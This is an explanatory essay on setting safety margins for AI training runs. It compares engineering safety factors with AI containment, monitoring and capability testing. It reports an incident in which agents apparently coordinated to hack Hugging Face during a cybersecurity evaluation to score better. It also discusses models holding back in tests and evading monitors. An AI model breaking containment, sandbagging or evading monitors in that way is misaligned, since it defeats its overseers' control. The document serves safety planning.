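# Setting safety margins when a model's capability level is unknown before training finishes

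## What a safety margin is and why training runs need one

In AI development, a safety margin is the distance between the capability a developer expects a new model to have and the highest capability at which the developer has shown that its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that limit the harm a model can do, including the sealed-off computing environment it trains in (its containment), monitoring of its actions, controls on who may use it, and security for its files. Structural engineers leave a similar margin when they design a bridge to carry more than the heaviest traffic they expect, but they can usually measure the traffic first. An AI developer has to choose most of the safeguards before training starts, and learns how capable the model is only during or after training.

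Suppose a developer plans a training run ten times larger than its last one. Its security team tested the containment on the current model, which failed to escape, but has no stronger model to test it on. Better containment would take months to build, so the developer has to decide now whether the existing containment is enough. The answer depends on two things the developer doesn't know: how much better the new model will be at breaking out of computer systems, and how much better it would have to be to escape.

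OpenAI faced a version of this choice in the summer of 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused a late stage of training on its latest models for two weeks. In mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

### How developers measure capability

A large language model learns in two stages. In pretraining it learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next word fragment) in an enormous body of text. Its loss is a score for how badly it predicts. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the fragment that actually comes at position $i$, the loss over $N$ fragments is

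$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3, and a lower loss is better. Post-training follows pretraining. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the AI developer Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and Kaplan notes that models learn to write code and solve science problems at that stage. A forecast of loss therefore leaves out much of what a safeguard has to withstand.

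Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into a run. It is a useful yardstick because a developer can set it in advance, but methods also improve, so the same compute produces a better model each year. Effective compute corrects for this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defines it as roughly the compute that a model would have needed without any improvements in technique. If a run uses ten times the compute of the last one, and better methods make each unit of compute twice as effective, effective compute has risen twentyfold, or 1.3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Anthropic tracks effective compute by measuring how the model's performance scales, for example its loss on a test set, so a developer can plan the raw compute exactly and still be somewhat wrong about the effective compute.

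Developers can't determine from these numbers whether a model can break out of a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted programs) or coach someone through making a weapon, so they run capability tests, which set the model tasks related to the danger. They compare the results with a capability threshold, which is a level, set in advance in a policy, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, places its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity at a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

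*Issue Brief*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares thresholds based on compute, risk and capability. Compute thresholds are easy to measure, but they miss small dangerous models and catch large harmless ones. Risk thresholds, such as a maximum probability of some number of deaths, come closest to what people care about, but AI lacks the record of past failures that aviation regulators use to estimate such probabilities. Capability thresholds are the usual compromise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, found them in nine of the twelve company policies it compared.

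A threshold takes effect through an if-then commitment: if a model reaches level X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer will delay training or release if necessary. In an example from Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A developer that cannot do this should not store the model at all.

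The commitment appeals partly because people can agree on it even if they disagree about when the capability will arrive. Those who expect it soon get safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive expect to need little more than some tests. A newer proposal has the same form with a different X. As Kaplan recounts, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested in November 2026 that each laboratory adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross any of them until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a set milestone.

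An if-then commitment alone does not specify when the developer should start work on Y. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safeguards against the most serious risks can require significant resources and lead time. A developer that waits for a test to show X may therefore have to stop for months. To avoid stopping, it has to plan ahead, which requires some estimate of the margin.

### Margin and overshoot on a number line

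Many safeguards are adequate only because the model is weak. In 2023 Anthropic said the next class of models it was preparing for was unlikely to overcome even simple security measures meant to stop a model from stealing its own weights. The same measures might fail against a much stronger model. A safeguard's tested limit is the highest capability level at which someone has shown that it works.

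The numbers below are invented. The axis is effective compute, in orders of magnitude above the present model, standing in for capability.

```
A                                       B           C       D       E
|-------------------|-------------------|-----------|-------|-------|--->
0                  0.5                 1.0         1.3     1.5     1.7


|<---- margin ----->|


|<- overshoot ->|

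A  present model
B  capability the developer expects the new model to have
C  capability threshold
D  tested limit of the safeguards
E  where the new model actually ends up
```

The margin is the tested limit minus the expected capability, 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 orders of magnitude. Since $10^{0.5}$ is about 3.2, the safeguards have been shown to work for models up to as capable as the developer would expect from 3.2 times the forecast effective compute. In this example, the new model exceeds this margin, because the run uses ten times the present model's compute but produces the capability the developer would have expected from fifty times.

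Overshoot means training a model past a threshold before anyone has noticed. In the picture, the last test came before C and the next one came at E, so the overshoot is 0.4. For the first half of that distance, from C to D, the model is over the threshold and the developer is in breach of its policy, but there is still evidence that the safeguards are adequate. Past D there is no such evidence. C should therefore not lie to the right of D, because a model could then outgrow its safeguards without triggering a response. To catch the model earlier, developers often add an alert threshold, a test result somewhat below C that triggers a response. They call the distance from there to C the safety buffer. In 2023 Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, with tests after every fourfold rise. The buffer is different from the margin, since a developer can have a large buffer below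 C but no margin if its forecast for the finished model is already beyond D.

The developer planning the tenfold run is in that position. Its containment has a tested limit of 0, because it has been tried only on the present model. If the developer's methods have not improved, the expected capability is 1.0, and the margin is minus one order of magnitude. A negative margin means that the developer would be relying on strength for which it has no evidence, though the containment may still be strong enough.

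Measuring capability along a single line is a simplification, because a model can improve greatly at hacking while barely improving in biology. In practice, each danger needs its own line, and each safeguard needs its own tested limit on that line.

### Why testing the finished model is too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing a powerful AI model just before release, as most industries test their products before sale, can come too late to prevent harm. Unlike a car that nobody drives, an unreleased model can be dangerous. Someone can steal the weights, staff can misuse the model in secret, and the model itself may pursue aims that nobody intended while people at the company use it or even during training.

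Companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before the public sees them, according to *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The institute considers the industry's security probably insufficient against attackers such as nation-states, so a model's weights are at risk of theft throughout those months. Theft is also hard to undo. If a public model misbehaves, its developer can end that danger by switching off access, but stopping a training run leaves weights that can still be stolen. METR therefore treats training as much less reversible than release. A thief who has the weights can also remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

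Anthropic built its 2023 policy around this difference. Deployment risks arise from active use of a model, such as when a customer gets dangerous help from it. Containment risks arise from merely possessing it, since a thief could use it to build weapons or it could escape during internal use. Safeguards against deployment risks determine when the company may release a model, and safeguards against containment risks determine when it may train one or continue training. Anthropic counts misuse by its own staff as a deployment risk, although it can happen long before any release. A developer can put off sizing the margin for many deployment safeguards until it has a finished model to test, but it needs the margin for containment before the run. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model at the "High" threshold, and during development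 for one at "Critical", whatever the plans for release.

OpenAI disclosed that its models, including an unreleased one, hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, during an internal evaluation in July 2026 (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) describes hundreds of agents (copies of a model acting on their own) that coordinated on a message board and broke into Hugging Face to do better on a cybersecurity test. Researchers needed about a week to discover it, according to *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* (杨), a Chinese financial news report. In the same report, Pachocki explains that OpenAI already had monitoring tools that could detect what a model intended to do, but had not applied them to this evaluation because it had underestimated the system's capability.

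It was one incident, in a test of hacking skill, and some people at OpenAI regard it as a one-off. Mills also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of cases of problematic behavior. That figure includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to provoke the models. It also mixes internal testing with real-world use, and most of the cases are not known to have done any harm. The figure is therefore decent evidence that models act outside their limits before release, but a poor measure of how much damage they do.

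A developer could try to avoid the problem by running every model under its strongest safeguards, but this is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers (the computing used to run a model rather than update it), and says that securing its research environments has caused great cost and delays. Even the strongest available safeguards have been tested only up to a certain level of capability, which a large enough training run will exceed.

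### What the margin has to cover

The most obvious reason for a margin is that the capability forecast can be wrong. Developers extrapolate from smaller models, mostly with scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate performance to size, data or compute), and the new model can land to the right of B. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was at the Critical level, even though it had already evaluated the model. Before a training run, developers have only the forecast, so the uncertainty is presumably wider.

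The margin also has to cover skills that tests miss and gains made after testing. A test shows what a model did with the prompts, tools and time it had, and as Anthropic conceded in 2023, developers have no way to put a true upper bound on what a model can do. A model may refuse a dangerous task in testing even though it has the skill to do it. Better tools or a little further training may also add skill after the last test, which would move E to the right on the number line, and someone who stole the model could make these improvements too. Anthropic allowed for some of this by counting a model as dangerous if techniques costing less than 1% of its training budget would make it so.

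Doubt about the safeguard itself moves D to the left. When a team of attackers fails to break a containment system, the developer learns only that those people failed in the time they had. A more patient team might have found a way through, or the system in daily use may differ from the one they attacked. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI rebuilt parts of its research environment to remove potentially vulnerable shared services and cut back standing access rights, weak points that were there whichever model was running.

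## How engineers size safety margins

Structural engineers have the same two worries as an AI developer: the load may be heavier than they expect, and the structure may be weaker. They traditionally allow for both with a factor of safety, the structure's strength divided by its expected load. A bridge with a factor of 2 can carry twice the expected load. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) traces the term to an engineering manual of 1858 and notes that a German railway engineer was recommending a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s.

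An engineer has to specify which load a safety factor multiplies. US aviation rules use the limit load, which the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines as the maximum load expected in service. The structure has to withstand the limit load times the factor. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the factor at 1.5 for airliners, and the factor for large helicopters is the same. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) also uses limit loads, but with a different factor for each kind of part. The table gives some of these factors, along with the one in the basic American design rules for industrial pressure vessels.

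| Structure | Minimum factor against breaking |
|---|---|
| Metal spacecraft structure | 1.4 |
| Airliner or large helicopter | 1.5 |
| Crewed spacecraft module, internal pressure only | 2.0 |
| Glass on a robotic spacecraft, tested | 3.0 |
| The same glass, unpressurized and never tested | 5.0 |
| Industrial pressure vessel | 3.5 |
| Load-bearing spacecraft fabric | 2.0 |
| The same fabric, if its failure could cost a life or the vehicle | 4.0 |

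NASA accepts a low safety factor for metal spacecraft parts because metal is predictable and extra weight is a serious drawback, but it requires careful analysis and testing in return. Glass always contains flaws, and moisture helps its cracks grow under stress, so handbook strength values can be misleading. For small airplanes, the eCFR requires a special factor for parts with an uncertain critical design value, parts that are likely to deteriorate in service, and parts that vary because of manufacturing or inspection methods.

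Engineers also use larger margins where failure would do more harm. Under American rules, a gas pipeline in open country can run at up to 72% of the pressure at which its steel would start to yield. Where 46 or more buildings stand along the route, the limit is 50%, which raises the safety factor from about 1.4 to 2 for the same steel.

### Two designs with the same factor

A single ratio leaves out how much the strength and the load vary. Let $R$ be the strength and $S$ the load. Each has a mean, $\mu$, and a standard deviation, $\sigma$, which measures how far it typically strays from the mean. The structure survives if $R - S$ is positive. If $R$ and $S$ vary independently, the squares of their standard deviations add, so the standard deviation of the gap is $\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2}$. Dividing the average gap by this number gives the reliability index:

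$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2}}$$

UBC's *Slides on The Basic Reliability Problem* (2024) credit the formula to a 1969 paper by C. A. Cornell. The index counts the standard deviations between the average outcome and failure. If $R$ and $S$ follow normal distributions (bell curves), the probability of failure is

$$P_f = \Phi(-\beta)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. In the table that Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026) gives its students, an index of 1.28 corresponds to a failure probability of 1 in 10, 3.09 to 1 in 1,000 and 4.75 to 1 in a million.

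For example, a beam might have a mean strength of 150 with a standard deviation of 15, and a mean load of 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The factor of safety is 150/100 = 1.5. The gap between strength and load averages 50 and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{225 + 400} = 25$, so $\beta = 50/25 = 2$ and the beam has about a 2.3% chance of failing.

A second beam has the same averages but wider spreads, 150 ± 20 and 100 ± 30. The gap now has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400 + 900} \approx 36$, so $\beta \approx 1.39$ and the chance of failure is about 8%. The second beam is more than three times as likely to fail as the first, even though both have a safety factor of 1.5.

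The European building codes set a target index of 3.8 over 50 years (Vrouwenvelder, 2014, *Reliability based structural design*), which means a failure probability a little below 1 in 10,000. To reach that target with the same spreads, the first beam would need an average strength of 195 (a factor of 1.95) and the second about 237 (a factor of 2.37).

Probabilities this small depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curves. Duke University also gives a version of the index for lognormal distributions, which have a longer tail on the high side. For the original first beam, switching to lognormal curves with the same averages and spreads raises the failure probability only from 2.3% to 2.9%. For the strengthened beam, the probability rises from about 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 1,600, nearly nine times as high. Engineers often lack the data to decide which curve is right, because they have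 measured plenty of ordinary loads but few extreme ones. Hansson gives this as a major reason they still use safety factors even for dangers they would in theory prefer to treat with probabilities.

### Designing for a heavy load and a weak structure

A 2.3% chance of collapse would be unacceptable in a real building. The beam's factor of 1.5 compares average strength with average load, whereas building codes start from pessimistic values of both. BSI's *EN 1990* (2002), the basis of the European structural codes, calls these characteristic values. A material's characteristic strength is normally the level that only 5% of samples fall below. For wind, snow and other weather loads, the characteristic value is the level with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year.

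By this comparison, the second beam falls further short than the first. The first beam's low strength, which it has a 5% chance of falling below, is about 125. Its high load, which the load has a 5% chance of exceeding, is about 133, so the beam is too weak by about 8. For the second beam, the low strength is 117 and the high load is 149, a shortfall of 32.

The engineer then adds partial factors, which are separate factors for each source of uncertainty. The characteristic load $F_k$ goes up by one factor and the characteristic strength $R_k$ comes down by another, and the design passes if

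$$\gamma_F F_k \le \frac{R_k}{\gamma_M}$$

A report by the Belgian cement federation, Febelcem, derives the load factor from the target index. For a load whose standard deviation is 10% of its average, the result is

$$\gamma_F = 1.05 \times (1 + 0.7 \times 3.8 \times 0.10) \approx 1.33$$

Here 1.05 allows for errors in the calculation model, 3.8 is the target index, and 0.7 is a standard weight for how much of the total uncertainty comes from the load. If the load varies by only 5%, the factor falls to 1.19. An engineer who learns more about a load can therefore cut the factor without making the structure less safe.

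According to Vrouwenvelder, the derivation assumes, among other things, that loads and strengths are independent and that their distributions are known. The codes also meet their reliability target only roughly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre assessed building parts designed under the national versions of the codes in 20 countries and found that their reliability varied rather widely and sometimes fell below the target.

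### Dangers without a probability

Hansson says a safety factor has to cover heavier loads and worse materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Statistics can often describe loads and materials, but they help much less with mistakes in the theory or its application, because a calculation cannot easily be corrected for the chance that it is wrong. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that engineers need both probabilistic methods and safety factors. They find probabilities useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps, but consider safety factors indispensable against dangers that cannot be given a meaningful probability. NASA relies more on safety factors and approves probabilistic criteria only case by case.

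A moderate safety factor gives little protection against a large mistake. The engineers Thorburn and MacArthur argue that focusing too much on partial factors hides the real risk, which comes from gross errors in design or construction. Using a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.4 hardly matters if someone has left out half the reinforcement.

Toxicologists use much larger factors because they extrapolate from animals to people. They usually start from the highest dose that caused no visible harm in laboratory animals. They divide it by ten because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. An animal dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight becomes a limit of 0.5 for people. Regulators can add further factors when the studies were short or incomplete. Each factor of ten is a round number rather than a measurement, but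 it covers a specific gap in the evidence, and good data on that gap can justify a smaller factor.

Nuclear engineers also add layers of protection that back each other up. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2015) summarizes the international approach to reactor safety as a set of barriers and five levels of "defence in depth". The early levels prevent faults and keep them from growing into accidents, and the later ones limit the damage if an accident happens. Hansson describes the same idea in Sweden's plan to put nuclear waste in copper canisters, pack clay around them and bury them deep in rock. By the usual standards of risk analysis, the canister would not need so much backup, but the clay and rock are there in case it fails for a reason the analysis left out.

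Hansson also imagines a shipbuilder who calculates that a new ship is practically unsinkable and that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson argues that a good engineer would install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. The objection to this reasoning is that one can always imagine another error and demand another barrier. Probabilities help engineers decide how many barriers are enough. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Use and Development of Probabilistic Safety Assessments at Nuclear Facilities* (2019) calls probabilistic assessments a necessary complement to the traditional analysis.

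Barriers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent barriers each fail 10% of the time, all three fail 0.1% of the time. A 1% chance of a single mistake that defeats all three raises the total to about 1.1%, eleven times as high.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An AI developer could substitute the finished model's capability for $S$ and the capability that its safeguards can withstand for $R$. The formulas would still work, but the developer would lack much of the evidence that supports them.

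Engineers can break steel samples by the thousand, but they know less about the strength of whole structures. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that most structures never collapse, so their real reserves of strength are generally unknown. AI developers lack even the equivalent of the steel samples, because there have been few generations of advanced models and each was trained somewhat differently. There are also few well-documented cases of a model defeating its containment.

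The load is also less stable. A bridge designer can assume that the next 50 years of wind will roughly resemble the last 50, but an AI developer deliberately increases the load with every new model. NASA requires well-defined limit loads before anyone applies its safety factors. It can also test a copy of a metal structure at 1.4 times the limit load. To test containment the same way, an AI developer would need a stronger model than the one it is planning for.

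AI also has no agreed unit of load. A factor of 1.5 means the same thing to every aircraft manufacturer, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that AI companies' capability thresholds differ substantially, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare them or verify that a model has crossed one. Effective compute is a common scale of sorts, but 3.2 times the effective compute does not make a model 3.2 times as good at escaping, so a 3.2-fold margin can't be meaningfully compared with an airliner's 1.5.

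In AI, a single mistake can distort both sides of the calculation. Suppose a model holds back in testing, or the testers don't know how to draw out its skill. It then scores low on the capability tests and also fails to break the containment, so the developer underestimates the load and overestimates the strength. If $\rho$ is the correlation between strength and load, the spread of the gap becomes

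$$\sigma_{R-S} = \sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_R\sigma_S}$$

If the first beam's strength tended to be low when the load was high, with a correlation of −0.5, $\beta$ would fall from 2 to 1.64 and the chance of failure would rise from 2.3% to 5%. Layers of AI safeguards can similarly fail together, because a forecast that underestimates a model's capability can leave the containment too weak and, as in the Hugging Face incident, the monitoring switched off.

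The most important difference is probably that a model can adapt to its safeguards. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function (2020)* compares AI with a bridge whose designer has divided the strength of the steel by 3. It is hard to know whether 3 is enough even for the bridge, because wind can make the deck oscillate and traffic may react to the oscillation in unforeseen ways. According to the paper, feedback loops in a complex learning algorithm are likely to be even more intractable, especially if it learns by interacting with people.

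Engineers know that people can change their behavior in response to a safety improvement. Hansson cites drivers who went faster or braked later once they had better brakes. Sabotage is a worse problem. Vrouwenvelder leaves it out of the discussion, calling deliberate attacks extremely difficult to model because the attacker is usually trying to produce a load greater than the resistance. A model trying to escape its containment belongs in this category, as does a thief trying to steal its weights. An attacker, unlike wind, looks for the weakest point, so the containment's worst flaw matters more than its average strength. A model that isn't trying to escape is more like an ordinary traffic load, though a developer would need good evidence before relying on that assumption.

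### What AI developers can still use

An AI developer who lacks statistics can still calculate the reliability index from values set by judgment. Structural engineers often lack statistics too, and Vrouwenvelder explains that the field generally treats a probability as a degree of belief, which the engineer revises as evidence comes in. *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the meaning of such a number is still disputed after more than 50 years of use. The developer should trust the result only when the probability is fairly large. In the beam example, the choice of curve hardly affected an estimate of 2% but changed an estimate of 1 in 14,000 almost ninefold.

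Under this method, a margin also has to grow with uncertainty about both the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards. Half an order of magnitude may be ample for a run that closely resembles the last one but far too little for one that uses a new training method. The developer should compare a pessimistic forecast of capability with a pessimistic estimate of what the safeguards can withstand, as a building code does, instead of comparing two averages.

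Toxicology may be the closest precedent for sizing the individual allowances, because toxicologists also extrapolate from subjects they can test to ones they can't. An AI developer could set one allowance for the step from small models to a large one and another for skills that its tests miss. If the allowances are expressed in orders of magnitude, the developer would add them, which is equivalent to multiplying factors as toxicologists do. It would make no sense to copy toxicology's factors of ten, since they reflect experience with animals and chemicals.

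A good safety record can be misleading. Henry Petroski, a historian of engineering, argued in *Design Paradigms* (1994) that long success tempts engineers to stretch a proven design until it fails in a way that did not matter in earlier versions. Suspension bridges grew longer, lighter and more flexible for decades before wind shook the Tacoma Narrows Bridge apart in 1940. Containment that has held through several generations of models can mislead in the same way, because all the evidence comes from models weaker than the next one.

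Under NASA's rules, a project that wants to skip strength tests on a metal structure generally has to use larger safety factors. It also needs a separate argument for skipping the tests, for example that the structure closely resembles one that has already passed. Similarly, an AI developer cannot plan a wider margin instead of testing its safeguards, because the margin is measured from the tested limit.

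## Finding the capability level up to which a safeguard holds

To find the tested limit of a safeguard, a developer first needs a scale for measuring model capability. The developer should be able to forecast a new model's position on that scale before training it. A higher score should mean more of the danger the safeguard is meant to prevent. Scores should also continue to differ between models as they improve, but many tests saturate, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that further progress barely shows.

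### Choosing a scale

Effective compute is the easiest scale to forecast because the developer chooses most of it in advance. It also has no maximum, but it is only weakly linked to danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends using compute at most as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. Two models with the same effective compute can differ a lot in hacking skill if one was trained on more programming tasks during reinforcement learning.

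A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, and a benchmark made of hacking tasks tracks the danger of hacking much better than compute does. But it saturates. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which a simple formula can approximate:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of tasks the model solves, $C$ is its capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ sets how steeply the score rises. If $a$ is 1, a model has to gain 1.1 units of capability to go from 50% to 75%, and the same amount to go from 97% to 99%. A few faulty questions could hide the difference between 97% and 99%.

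A composite index uses the same formula in reverse. Statisticians fit $C$, $D$ and $a$ to the scores of many models on many benchmarks, and the $C$ values form the index. It saturates slowly, because its makers can add harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate, and it moves more smoothly than a single score. However, it measures general ability, so a model can rise on the index by improving at mathematics while its hacking ability stays the same. More worryingly, a model can also improve at hacking without rising on the index.

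METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is how long skilled people take to do the task, and most of the tasks are in software. One of the method's main developers warned in a note published in January (METR, 2026) that a horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean the model can work alone for 16 hours. The same developer estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling about every three and a half months.

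The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any individual measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. This would hardly matter if the developer had also measured the tested limit as a time horizon, because the error would shift both by the same factor, but it would matter a great deal if the limit came from elsewhere, such as an expert's guess that a successful sabotage would take a skilled person a week.

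Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in the collection from which METR drew many of its own have public solutions, so models have probably seen some of the answers in training. It is unclear how many of those tasks METR used to measure the horizon. METR is also running out of hard tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do.

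| Scale | Can a developer forecast it? | Does it track the danger? | Does it saturate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Yes, mostly | Poorly | No |
| Score on one benchmark | Less reliably | Well, if it tests the dangerous skill | Often quickly |
| Time horizon | The trend, better than the exact level | Partly, since most tasks are in software | When the hard tasks run out |
| Composite index | Fairly well | Only in general | Slowly, if its makers keep adding harder tests |

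A developer probably needs two of these scales: effective compute or a composite index for planning the run, and a benchmark of the dangerous skill for testing the safeguard. To connect the two, it can plot its earlier models' benchmark scores against their effective compute and read off the effective compute that corresponds to the tested limit. The points will scatter around the trend, which adds to the uncertainty the margin has to cover.

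### Safeguards that rely on what a model cannot do

A basic sandbox is enough for a model that is bad at hacking, and light supervision may be enough for one that cannot carry out a long plan without giving itself away. The evidence that such a safeguard is enough comes from tests that the model fails. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, covers skills such as keeping secrets, acting carefully and decisively, and reasoning in ways that people cannot read. The safeguard's tested limit is the capability of the strongest model that clearly failed the tests.

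Showing that a model rarely succeeds at a task takes many trials. If a model fails 30 attempts out of 30, its true success rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Whether that is reassuring depends on the harm. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a plan of 100 steps only about 0.6% of the time, because $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. But a harm that takes a single action needs only one success, and a widely used model gets many chances. In a pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) similarly found strong reassurance against harms that require long, reliable work without detection, and less against harms that a one-off action could cause.

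Once a model passes the tests, the developer doesn't know the limit of its capability. The model may be too capable for the safeguard, or the tests may have been too easy. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and the results were roughly in line with the trend. When METR (2026) assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1, it ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on past trends and information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. That can support a sensible estimate, but it is weaker evidence of a limit than a model trying the dangerous task and failing. Even a failure proves little if the testers didn't draw out the model's skill well.

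### Safeguards that rely on a monitor keeping up

A monitor is a person or another AI system that checks what a model is doing and raises an alarm. Its protection weakens as the model outgrows it, so the limit depends on the gap between the two. If the monitor has capability $M$ and still works when the model is $g$ ahead of it, then

$$\text{limit} = M + g$$

A developer can test a monitor across this gap using models it already has. Suppose its previous model is 0.8 orders of magnitude of effective compute behind the present one. Testers plant misbehavior in the present model's work, and the previous model reliably catches it, so the monitor works across a gap of 0.8. If the developer then uses the present model, at 0, to monitor its successor, the estimated limit is 0.8. That is below the 1.0 that the developer in the earlier example expects from its tenfold run.

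The 0.8 is an extrapolation, not a tested limit. The same gap may be harder to cover at a higher capability level, for instance if stronger models do more of their reasoning in a form the monitor can't read. Still, it is better evidence than the developer can get for containment, where no older pair of models would settle the question.

The main measurement is the share of planted misbehavior that the monitor catches without raising too many false alarms. If it catches 95 cases out of 100, the true rate for cases of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%. The larger doubt is whether the planted cases resemble what a model would do if it were trying to avoid notice. METR has built a prototype test that measures how well monitors catch agents doing side tasks and how well the agents evade detection.

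A tested limit also applies only where the safeguard is running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an 11-month gap in which Anthropic's automatic filters for bioweapons content were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic revised its February risk assessment for the worse after finding the gap.

### Safeguards against outside attackers

Other safeguards have to stop people, such as thieves who want the weights or users who try to trick the model into helping with a weapon. Whether these safeguards hold depends on the attackers' skill and money. The model's capability matters because a more dangerous model is worth more to steal and its theft does more harm.

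Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, the attackers that safeguards should withstand depend on what the model can do. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. If it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new types, the safeguards should hold against a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. If it can automate AI research, they should hold even against teams backed by the most powerful states. Anthropic expects the last two cases to require security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND.

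To find the limit, a developer can hire skilled attackers to test its defenses, or pay outsiders who report flaws. This gives some idea of the strongest attacker the defenses can stop. The developer then has to judge how capable a model could become before a stronger attacker would make a serious attempt. Testing can't determine this, because it depends on the plans of criminals and governments. The limit can also fall while the model stays the same, if attackers get better tools or another government takes an interest. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will keep meeting its own standard against attackers who continually adapt. This limit is probably the least certain of those in this section.

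### How much current safety arguments rest on limited capability

For sabotage by the model itself, developers still depend heavily on what models cannot do. Under Anthropic's policy, a developer's argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations" if the risk is only just plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to combine restrictions, monitoring, capability tests and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive or sabotage.

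Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then argues that severe misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behavior without Anthropic knowing. If it were present, Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so safety would depend heavily on the model's lack of capability. Yet Anthropic lists as its first limitation that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and as its second that capabilities may change suddenly with scale. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low".

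METR reviewed this part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

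Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models for their review, so they were judging Anthropic's argument. They described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

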